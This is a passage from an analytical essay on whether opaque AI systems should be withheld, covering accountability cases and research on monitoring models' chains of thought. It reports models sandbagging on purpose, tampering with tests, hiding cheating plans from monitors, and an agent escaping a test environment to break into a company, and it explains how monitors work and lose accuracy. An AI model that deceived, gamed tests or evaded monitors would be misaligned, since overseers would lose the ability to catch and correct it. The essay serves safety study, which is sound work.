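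Even so, the premise is too strong, because examining a model's reasoning may not rule out a harmful aim either. Someone who searches a model's activations and finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. A more careful premise would be that tests alone are too weak for some systems, and that evidence about their reasoning could partly make up for this weakness.

### Trusting people whose minds are opaque

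Konrad and colleagues compare AI systems with surgeons to argue that people already have a way of handling opaque experts. A licensing board asks a surgeon for training, examinations and supervised practice, but never for a theory of how she thinks. Hospitals then monitor her results, patients can sue, and the board can take away her licence. Konrad and colleagues also cite a 2019 argument by Zerilli and colleagues that people may demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers.

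The comparison is helpful for ordinary mistakes. If a surgeon's patients recover at the expected rate, her hospital has good evidence that she is competent, and it could collect the same kind of evidence about an AI system. The comparison is less helpful for hidden aims.

Because the examiners are human too, they know from experience what fatigue, vanity and greed do to people. They can also usually infer that a candidate who performs a difficult operation can manage a simpler, related one. AI abilities are less even. Konrad and colleagues describe a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

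A surgeon who secretly wanted to harm patients would have to hide it through a decade of training, and would risk prison if she acted on it. Nobody knows whether anything would deter a model in the same way. There is also only one of her, while thousands of hospitals could run copies of the same agent, with the same weights and therefore the same hidden fault.

Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that all such arrangements assume the overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. A panel of surgeons can judge another surgeon's decision to operate, but no panel may have a comparable way to judge an AI system that became much more capable than its members.

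In some respects, AI systems are easier to examine than people. Engineers can run a hospital's AI agent on the same case ten thousand times, changing one word each time, and record all its activations. A licensing board cannot test a surgeon this way. It may therefore be reasonable to require more evidence about how a model reasons than about how a person does, because more can be obtained.

Institutions also do not rely on credentials alone when a hidden aim would be catastrophic. Armed forces vet the people who handle nuclear weapons but still require two of them to act together. This practice supports strict limits on what an AI system can do if its reasoning cannot be verified. It does not obviously support keeping the system out of all work, since the same officers may do less dangerous things alone.

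### From possible harm to withholding

The fourth premise depends on what a system can do and what it has access to. A model that sorts holiday photographs on a phone could have very strange aims without endangering anyone. The safety argument therefore covers only systems with dangerous skills or access, which are far fewer than all opaque systems.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if withholding a system is also better than a limited release under close watch, once the drawbacks of delay are counted. The case also depends on whether anyone can meet the condition, since "until we understand it" could mean a year of work or a permanent ban.

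Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts much of the argument but does not draw its conclusion. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he wrote that AI systems would become central to the economy and national security, and would have so much autonomy that he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work." He also described a version of the problem with tests, writing that because researchers could not catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, they had only theoretical arguments about deception, which some people found compelling and others laughable.

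Amodei hoped that interpretability would eventually work like a brain scan, revealing most of a model's problems, including any tendency to lie or seek power. He thought this might take five to ten years, but that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

In response to that mismatch in dates, Amodei asked for more interpretability research, light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on the export of advanced chips to China. He did not ask for a halt, since he believed that people could steer the technology's progress but not stop it. The export controls might give democratic countries a lead, and they could use part of it to get interpretability working before they build the most powerful systems. That delay is the closest the essay comes to withholding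 systems. People who quote his "unacceptable" in support of a general shutdown are adding a conclusion he did not draw.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since gone further in one respect by proposing, according to Exame, to limit the advance of models until there are more reliable ways to supervise them. But a developer might meet that condition without understanding how a model reasons.

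### The accountability argument

The argument about fairness does not depend on hidden aims or catastrophes:

1. Institutions owe people reasons for decisions that seriously affect them.
2. Somebody must answer for each such decision, and nobody can do so properly unless others can scrutinise how it came about.
3. An opaque system provides neither the reasons nor the means of scrutiny.
4. Institutions should therefore withhold opaque systems from such decisions until people can explain them.

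The first premise has support in political theory and law. Rost draws on a tradition in which authority is legitimate only if it can justify its decisions with reasons accessible to the people those decisions bind. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons.

People's explanations of their own decisions are less reliable than this ideal implies. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but when asked why, nobody mentioned position. A loan officer's account of her own decision may be no more reliable, so it seems unfair to reject an AI system because nobody can say what really caused its output.

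But a reason can justify a decision without describing what happened in anyone's head. If a lender says an applicant's income was too low, the applicant can show that the figure is wrong, and a court can ask why the lender accepted someone who earned less. An institution could give the same kind of reason for a decision that involved AI. One way, which requires no access to the model's internals, is to vary the application until the result changes, then tell the applicant, for example, that an extra £2,000 of income would have been enough.

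Such a statement may still leave out important information. The extra income might change the result only for applicants from certain neighbourhoods. No single applicant could discover that, but auditors sometimes can by comparing many cases. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica did this without access to the program's formula, which the developer kept secret.

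### Who answers for the decision

The second premise, which O'Keefe and Winter state in their subtitle, is that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They hold that advances in what AI can do must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

The political scientist Mark Bovens divided accountability into three parts, which Rost applies to AI: others must be able to observe what someone did, require them to justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences. If the hospital's agent deleted the backups, an inquiry could probably establish that. But if nobody could tell whether the cause was a defect in training, the hospital's own instructions or a misread warning, the vendor and the hospital could blame each other, and the inquiry would struggle to judge either.

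A legislature could avoid this by making the hospital pay for any damage its agent caused, whatever the reason, as the law already does for some dangerous activities. Strict liability would compensate patients and give hospitals a reason to choose their agents carefully. But people still would not know how to prevent the next deletion, and money is a poor substitute for an explanation when a decision has sent someone to prison.

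The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced that case with COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It could not verify the program's method, but it allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they came with written warnings about the program's limitations and did not determine the sentence. Rost points out that the obstacle was legal, not technical, since anyone with statistical training could have assessed the program if the company had disclosed it. A government could therefore satisfy the argument by requiring companies to disclose their trade secrets, without waiting for advances in interpretability.

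Rost argues that disclosure stops working for the most capable models because overseers cannot learn what they need to know from full access to the weights and training logs. He compares six arrangements, from sentencing programs to voluntary company commitments. He rated them all himself, and he acknowledges that those for the most capable systems may look weak only because institutions designed them badly.

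National security agencies may combine official secrecy with AI systems that are hard to understand. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* argues that classification already makes it hard to confirm that the US executive branch acts legally and justifies its decisions, and that AI makes this harder. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that AI tools shift power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers. If such a system wrongly flags someone, that person may never learn that it exists, so even a fully understandable model would not help them unless someone with clearance had a duty to check it.

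### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London disputes the third premise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he compared opaque medical software with drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers still do not fully know why lithium stabilizes mood. London argued that good evidence that a treatment works can justify a doctor in using it, even if she cannot explain why it works. He wanted the same standard for software, with each system carefully validated for a particular task and used only for that task.

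Patients have also died because doctors trusted a plausible explanation. Doctors used to give some patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, on the theory that irregular beats lead to sudden death. The danger became clear only when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its full results in 1991, compared two such drugs with a placebo. Of the 755 patients who received one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received the placebo.

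Measuring a model's accuracy can miss dangerous errors, as a medical project from the 1990s shows. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which produced readable rules from the same records, generated a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthmatic patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and a doctor who followed the rule would have sent them home.

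The network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. The team therefore kept it away from patients and chose a less accurate model that they could read. Caruana and colleagues describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). London could reply that the records were the wrong test, and that a trial of the network in actual use would have exposed the problem. That is true, but some patients in the trial might have died as a result.

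The comparison with medicines fails more seriously for the safety argument. A drug such as lithium may cause an unexpected side effect after ten years, but it will not act differently because somebody is measuring it. Trials therefore provide stronger evidence about a drug than tests do about a model that can recognise them.

Konrad and colleagues propose replacing the demand for explanation with what they call calibrated verification. They would authorise a system only for a specific use, and only if it had six things: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each scores 1 or 0, and the overall result is the lowest of the six scores, so excellent monitoring cannot make up for the lack of an appeal process.

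This standard would also keep many systems out of use. A 2024 review that they cite found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by American regulators (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective study for monitoring the device after release. They also find that sentencing programs lack strong checks, monitoring and ways to appeal. They and supporters of the accountability argument would therefore often withhold the same systems, but would disagree about what should be required to release them.

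### Using a model that people can read

The accountability argument's conclusion is easiest to accept when withholding an opaque system means giving up nothing. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this happens more often than people think. She stated her advice in the title of her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*.

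Rudin objected to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the simple model agrees with the original in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell whether his case is one of them. If it agreed in every case, the institution could use the simple model instead of the original.

Her main example, an alternative to COMPAS, is a short list of rules found by a computer program. It predicts a new arrest within two years only if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Other researchers, whom Konrad and colleagues cite, found that COMPAS did no better there than a model that used two pieces of information.

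A defendant can check those rules against his own record in a minute. The rules may still be unfair, but because he can read them, he can object to them, perhaps by asking why his age or sex should count against him. It is better for a court to hear that argument than one about a secret score.

Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. In the pneumonia research, Caruana and colleagues later built an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones they compared it with. In both cases the data were tables with columns people already understood, such as age and number of previous offences.

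Language models work on material that does not come in such columns. Nobody has written a short set of rules that can summarise a patient's notes or repair a hospital's servers, so Rudin's condition of equal performance is not met for these tasks, and her rule does not forbid using an opaque system. A parole board could replace COMPAS with a short set of rules, but the hospital would have to do without its agent or find another way to examine what the agent is doing while it works.

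## Checking a model by reading its written reasoning

A hospital that wants to monitor its agent can start with what the agent writes. Most agents now run on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought that another AI model can read in seconds. If the chain of thought mentions deleting the backups, software can stop the command before it runs.

### From transcript to alarm

Suppose the agent finds that a disk is nearly full. It writes a few paragraphs of reasoning and then issues a command. Before the command runs, software sends the monitor the instructions the agent was given, some or all of what the agent just wrote, and a question, such as whether the agent is about to destroy data it should keep.

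The monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions (commands, the tools' replies and the final answer), or everything. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested all three arrangements at OpenAI. In practice, OpenAI generally shows its monitors everything.

The monitor might then return a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the action is to do harm. Somebody at the hospital has to choose the score that sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones.

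After an alarm, the hospital can block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it in more depth, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the agent can easily try again.

OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Small programs called probes check a model's activations for suspicious patterns. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether to call a person. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet because of a configuration mistake. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes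 later.

OpenAI also replayed a July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. Fifteen minutes is quick enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day, but the hospital's agent could delete the backups in a second, so the hospital would have to hold each risky command until the monitor has cleared it.

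### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose copies of the agent in hospitals across a country take a million actions a week, ten of which are harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Each week, it will catch nine or ten of the harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is then real. At five minutes each, checking the alarms takes more than 830 hours a week, enough work for about 21 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would see a real case roughly once every two weeks and might well have stopped paying attention by then.

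Moving the threshold changes the balance. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Score that triggers an alarm | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.9 | 50,000 |
| 60 | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| 90 | 7 | 100 |

The hospitals could keep the threshold at 60 and pass every alarm to a second monitor. If the second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms and nine real ones would remain, which one person could check in a day or so. But two monitors often make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same family of models. A harmless command that sets off one will then set off the other, and both may miss a well-disguised harmful command.

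### Why a model might write down its plans

Monitoring an agent's written reasoning is useful only if that reasoning is revealing. In July 2025, Korbak and 40 co-authors, including researchers from rival AI companies, a British government institute and several universities, gave two reasons to expect that it often would be.

Hard tasks force a model to write down some of its reasoning. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, in which each forward pass sends information through the layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as text and reads that text on the next pass. The train problem is short enough to solve in one pass. A plan to break into a company, copy files and hide the evidence probably isn't, so the model has to keep parts of the plan in its chain of thought, as a person might use scratch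 paper.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write its reasoning in a code people can't read. They expect the reasoning to be readable by default because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

Written reasoning can also reveal misbehavior because models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. Developers of reasoning models usually reward only the final answer, not the chain of thought, so training does little to make the reasoning look innocent.

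The argument from necessity applies much better to elaborate sabotage than to the hospital's worry, because an agent can delete a folder with one short command, without writing any reasoning first. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the model did not need to write one.

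They also warned that readable reasoning might not last. Developers now do more of their training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and rewarding results alone doesn't keep the reasoning in plain English. If developers reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to leave things out of it. Even training the answers to sound pleasant could change the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Developers could also adopt architectures that feed a model's activations back into it, so that it doesn't need to reason in text.

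Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved copy of the weights. Withholding the later version because people could no longer follow its reasoning well enough would be a mild, reversible form of what Schmidt proposed.

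### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

Much early research tested whether a model's written reasoning showed how it had actually reached its answer. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often made up arguments for those answers and did not mention the hints.

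Both models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. In a paper published in July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava also criticised the test itself, showing that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. In the train problem, for instance, a note that a professor believes the answer is 67 might prompt a model to redo a subtraction it had got wrong. The model would then reach its answer through the corrected sums, but the test would count its reasoning as unfaithful because it didn't mention the professor. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

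Korbak and colleagues objected instead that such tests mostly use simple questions. A model can copy a hint without writing anything, so its failure to mention one is little evidence of whether it could leave a complicated plan out of its written reasoning.

Guan and colleagues argue that monitors need monitorability, rather than faithful reasoning, for most practical purposes. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will do harm. If the hospital's agent always writes "the disk is full" before deleting backups, a monitor can learn to stop it, even if that sentence played no part in causing the deletion.

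Monitorability also depends on the reader. If an agent reasons faithfully in French, a monitor that can't read French will learn nothing. Similarly, the AI jury that accepted the mistaken analysis of the null character could see the error but did not recognise it.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues planted hints from supposed authorities and asked a monitor which answers the hints had changed. The monitor got a small set of cases right, but a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the experiment did not show that reading the reasoning helped. Li and colleagues also found no compact mechanism behind the model's behaviour in seven analyses of its internals, which left open whether the reasoning was faithful.

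The hospital needs only monitorability to prevent a deletion. Investigators trying to find out why the agent deleted something would also need its reasoning to be faithful, or they might blame the wrong cause.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, run in 24 test environments. Researchers can't score a monitor unless they know what the model really did, so Guan and colleagues used three methods to establish this.

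*Intervention* evaluations change one thing about the task and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one, researchers gave models a cybersecurity question and told them that they would not be deployed if they turned out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. Some models answered wrongly on purpose, and one wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." The monitor had to find evidence that the warning had caused the change. The researchers told the monitor that every run had included the warning, although some had not, so that it could not get the answer from its own instructions.

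*Process* evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions. If every correct solution to a maths problem requires one of two theorems, and the model got the answer right, the monitor should be able to find one of those theorems in the model's reasoning. *Outcome-property* evaluations use tasks whose results show what the model did. If a programming task is impossible but all the tests pass, the model must have tampered with something.

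OpenAI combines the results into a score called g-mean², which is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases that it doesn't flag. The monitor in the hospital example scores 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. A monitor that flipped a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flagged every case would score 1 × 0 = 0.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. With ten harmful actions in a million, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time, even though its g-mean² would be 0. G-mean² doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so researchers can use it to compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does. For the same reason, a hospital can't work out from the score how many false alarms to expect, and the monitor that produced 10,000 of them scored 0.94.

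OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. Monitors given only a model's actions did moderately well, and those given only its reasoning did much better in almost every setting. Monitors usually did best with both, but Exame reports that British government testers later found a case in which adding the reasoning misled a monitor. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so OpenAI could make a model more monitorable by letting it think for longer, though this would take more computing power.

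Questioning the models about their work afterwards also helped. The researchers asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and showed the monitor both the replies and the new reasoning behind them. Showing the replies alone helped less, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies to the user.

Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can tell that a model is changing its answer to please the user. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the outside models it tested, but OpenAI designed the test and had access to the full reasoning of only three outside models. Other researchers can now check much of the work, because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

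### Models that can shape their own reasoning

Researchers use the term "controllability" for a model's ability to choose what appears in its chain of thought. A model with this ability could hide its reasoning from a monitor. The LessWrong version of *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* explains that controllability is difficult to test directly because current models seem to have little reason to evade monitors. Even a model with a reason might be too unreliable to succeed, or might be honest about what it was doing.

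The researchers therefore tested whether models could follow harmless instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. They gave 13 models more than 13,000 of these tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported success rates between 0.1% and 15.4% for current leading models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was about a year old by then, so OpenAI may not have counted it as current.

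The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time, so they evidently understood them. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and used it four more times. Telling models they were being monitored raised the success rate by at most four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point, and promised to report it for future models as an early warning.

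The warning came within six months, in figures that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and that Financial Express reported in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra followed instructions about its chain of thought in 60.9% of cases when that reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The score was 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March figures cover reasoning of other lengths, which affects the score, so the comparison with Sol is the fairer measure of the change.

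Astra also did worse on tests of monitorability itself. The system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reports "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitors that saw everything did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the card showing that OpenAI's standard evaluations, which did not encourage evasion, also found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning. Financial Express reports that Astra's monitorability fell further when researchers explicitly told it to evade monitoring.

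Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no chain of thought, only commands to tools. This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. The argument may still partly hold, because an agent that issues a command and reads the reply is also using text as working memory, and a monitor can read both. But commands show what an agent is doing more clearly than why it is doing it.

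OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives a more reassuring interpretation. The evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, so the company thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

Astra also seemed to behave better than Sol, triggering about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. If those warnings depended partly on reading its reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra revealed less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges, in a note added six days after publication, that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should also consider the limits of monitoring.

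In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning. He expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### What changes during training

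In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of why this was happening. According to Inc. Russia, it covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study used two indirect measures. One was controllability, and the other was how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, as when it answers "67" to the train problem immediately. The more problems a model can solve this way, the less of its reasoning it has to reveal.

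Models got better at answering without written reasoning as developers improved pretraining, the initial training to predict text. Developers measure its success by perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models, and associates the decline with new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without text.

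OpenAI reported in November that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The March study had seemed to show the reverse for reinforcement learning, because the controllability of one small model fell by more than a factor of ten while it trained on maths problems. Both results can be right, because OpenAI did not report that reinforcement learning always increases controllability, and results from one small model trained on maths are a poor guide to how a large model trained on many kinds of task will behave.

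The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers build more intelligent ones. Less than a year earlier, Guan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI then used, and the trends did not particularly worry them. Their reinforcement learning result came from only two training runs, and they warned that larger runs might be different.

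Neither proxy measures concealment directly. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning from habit, and one that can avoid capital letters may be unable to hide a plan. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, the more controllable models were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI itself calls the proxies imperfect. They are more convincing alongside the Astra results, because monitorability also declined there in direct tests.

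If the conclusion is correct, developers cannot avoid the problem just by being careful. Better text prediction is one of their main goals, and it also makes written reasoning less necessary.

### Why punishing bad thoughts can hide them

Penalising a model when a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning can teach it to cheat without writing down the plan. Suppose a training task gives one point for passing some tests and takes one away if the monitor finds such a plan. A model that works honestly passes 40% of the time, so it averages 0.4 points. A model that cheats always passes, but if it writes down its plan, the monitor catches it 90% of the time, so it averages 0.1. A model that cheats without writing down its plan averages close to 1.

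Because training favours whatever scores best, the penalty can lead the model to stop writing down its plan to cheat but continue cheating. The model then appears to behave better, while its cheating is harder for the developer to detect.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately created such a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The version they chose cheated in 86.3% of cases, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. They chose it because it hid its failures so well, so these figures represent a severe case rather than a typical one.

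In 2025, OpenAI advised developers not to train models to produce nice-sounding reasoning. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* saw developers who don't care as an obstacle, but thought customers might prefer honest reasoning because it helps them notice when a model has misunderstood them.

A developer can also break the rule by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this probably hadn't substantially affected how well those models could be monitored. An outside reviewer largely agreed, writing in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

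Leaving the reasoning alone also has a drawback, because supervising it could make the model substantially safer. Korbak and colleagues thought this plausible, though far from clear, and would accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in the model's aims. But a developer who had taught a model to hide its reasoning might see the same apparent improvement.

### Whether developers can train for monitorability

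Anwar and colleagues think developers should protect written reasoning from bad incentives and also add a stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about what it then does. The reward uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor misses.

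Suppose the hospital's agent attempts the same task four times. In one attempt it writes that it will delete the backups to free space, and then deletes them. Given that reasoning, the probability of the deletion command was 0.9. Given the reasoning from any of the other three attempts, in which the agent planned to ask an administrator, it would have been 0.1. The average over all four is 0.3. The reward is the logarithm of 0.9/0.3, about 1.1, divided by the length of the output. If the agent had written only "I'll sort out the disk" every time, the deletion would have been equally probable given any of the four texts, so the ratio would have been 1 and the reward 0.

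This reward alone has two weaknesses. A model could raise its average reward by making clear reasoning even clearer while leaving vague reasoning unchanged, so the method caps the reward for text that is already informative. A model could also invent a private code in which "I'll sort out the disk" means deletion. To discourage this, the method penalises changes in what the model does after a given piece of reasoning.

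The researchers first tried the method on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that they had trained to write shorter reasoning. An AI judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether a person can understand it), two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). On one set of science questions, the shortening had reduced the average score from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss, which would bring the score to about 3.66, and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On a set of competition maths problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

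The researchers then tried to repair the model that hid its cheating. Afterward, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9% of honest solutions. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but falsely flagged 20.1% of honest solutions.

The repaired model also cheated less often, in 26.6% of cases instead of 86.3%. In 1,000 attempts, the original model would have cheated about 863 times and escaped detection about 851 times, while the repaired one would have cheated 266 times and escaped about 167 times. Most of the drop in undetected cheating therefore came from the model cheating less, and a smaller part came from the monitor catching more of the cheating that remained. A hospital would welcome either change, but its monitor would still miss more than 60% of the cheating.

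The method also helped with models that nobody had damaged first. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a LessWrong summary of the work, reports that monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses and that the models' reasoning had more influence on their final answers.

There is a mathematical reason for caution. If X is the task, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that a monitor cares about, then:

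I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The left side, which the training increases, is how much a reader can learn about the output from the reasoning. The first term on the right is how much they can learn about the property, such as whether the agent will delete backups, and the second is how much they can learn about everything else in the output. Training could increase the total by making the agent write more about the wording of its reports, which wouldn't help a reader predict whether it will delete backups. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) acknowledges that the method therefore cannot guarantee better monitoring of any particular property, although monitors generally became more accurate in its experiments.

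The results show that monitorability can go up as well as down, at least in models much weaker than Astra. On the science questions, the training made no meaningful difference to how well GPT-OSS-120B could shape its reasoning on request. It is encouraging that the training did not teach the model to conceal anything, but a model that already had Astra's control over its reasoning would probably keep it after the training.

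## Reasoning that never appears as text

A monitor can read a chain of thought only if the model writes one. Korbak and colleagues expected that hard tasks would force ordinary models to write out their reasoning because of how those models are built. But developers can build models that do more of their reasoning in activations instead of text. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

### Why long calculations have to pass through text

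When a 60-layer model works on the train problem, the software stores the activations from each forward pass for later passes to use, but each layer can use only what lower layers stored. If layer 50 calculates that 38 passengers boarded, later passes can use that figure only from layer 51 onwards, which leaves ten layers for the rest of the calculation. If the model writes "38", the next pass receives it at the first layer and can use all 60 layers.

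Text can carry much less information than a model's activations, as Wang, Cai and colleagues explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026). A token from a vocabulary of *V* tokens carries at most log₂ *V* bits, or about 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The activations behind that token might be 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits. Much of that may be redundant, but the model still outputs only one token and drops the rest, including how close it came to picking a different one.

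Some long calculations don't need many steps in a row, because a network can do many operations at once. It can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. But if the number of people who board a train at each stop depends on how crowded it already is, the obvious method of calculating how many are on board has to finish the ninth stop before starting the tenth.

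*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points to a standard form of planning that no short sequence of parallel steps can solve in general, if widely believed conjectures are true. A model with a fixed number of layers would therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

### Feeding activations back into the model

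A model can get around the bottleneck by skipping the token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a system built at Meta and named for "chain of continuous thought". Instead of converting its final activations into a token, Coconut can use them directly as the input to the next pass, several times in a row, before it goes back to writing. It might get from the train problem to "67" without writing 29 or 38.

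The researchers had to teach the model this in stages. They first trained it on written solutions, then replaced the first written step with activations fed back into the model, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and tested it on school maths problems and on logic puzzles that require finding a path through linked statements.

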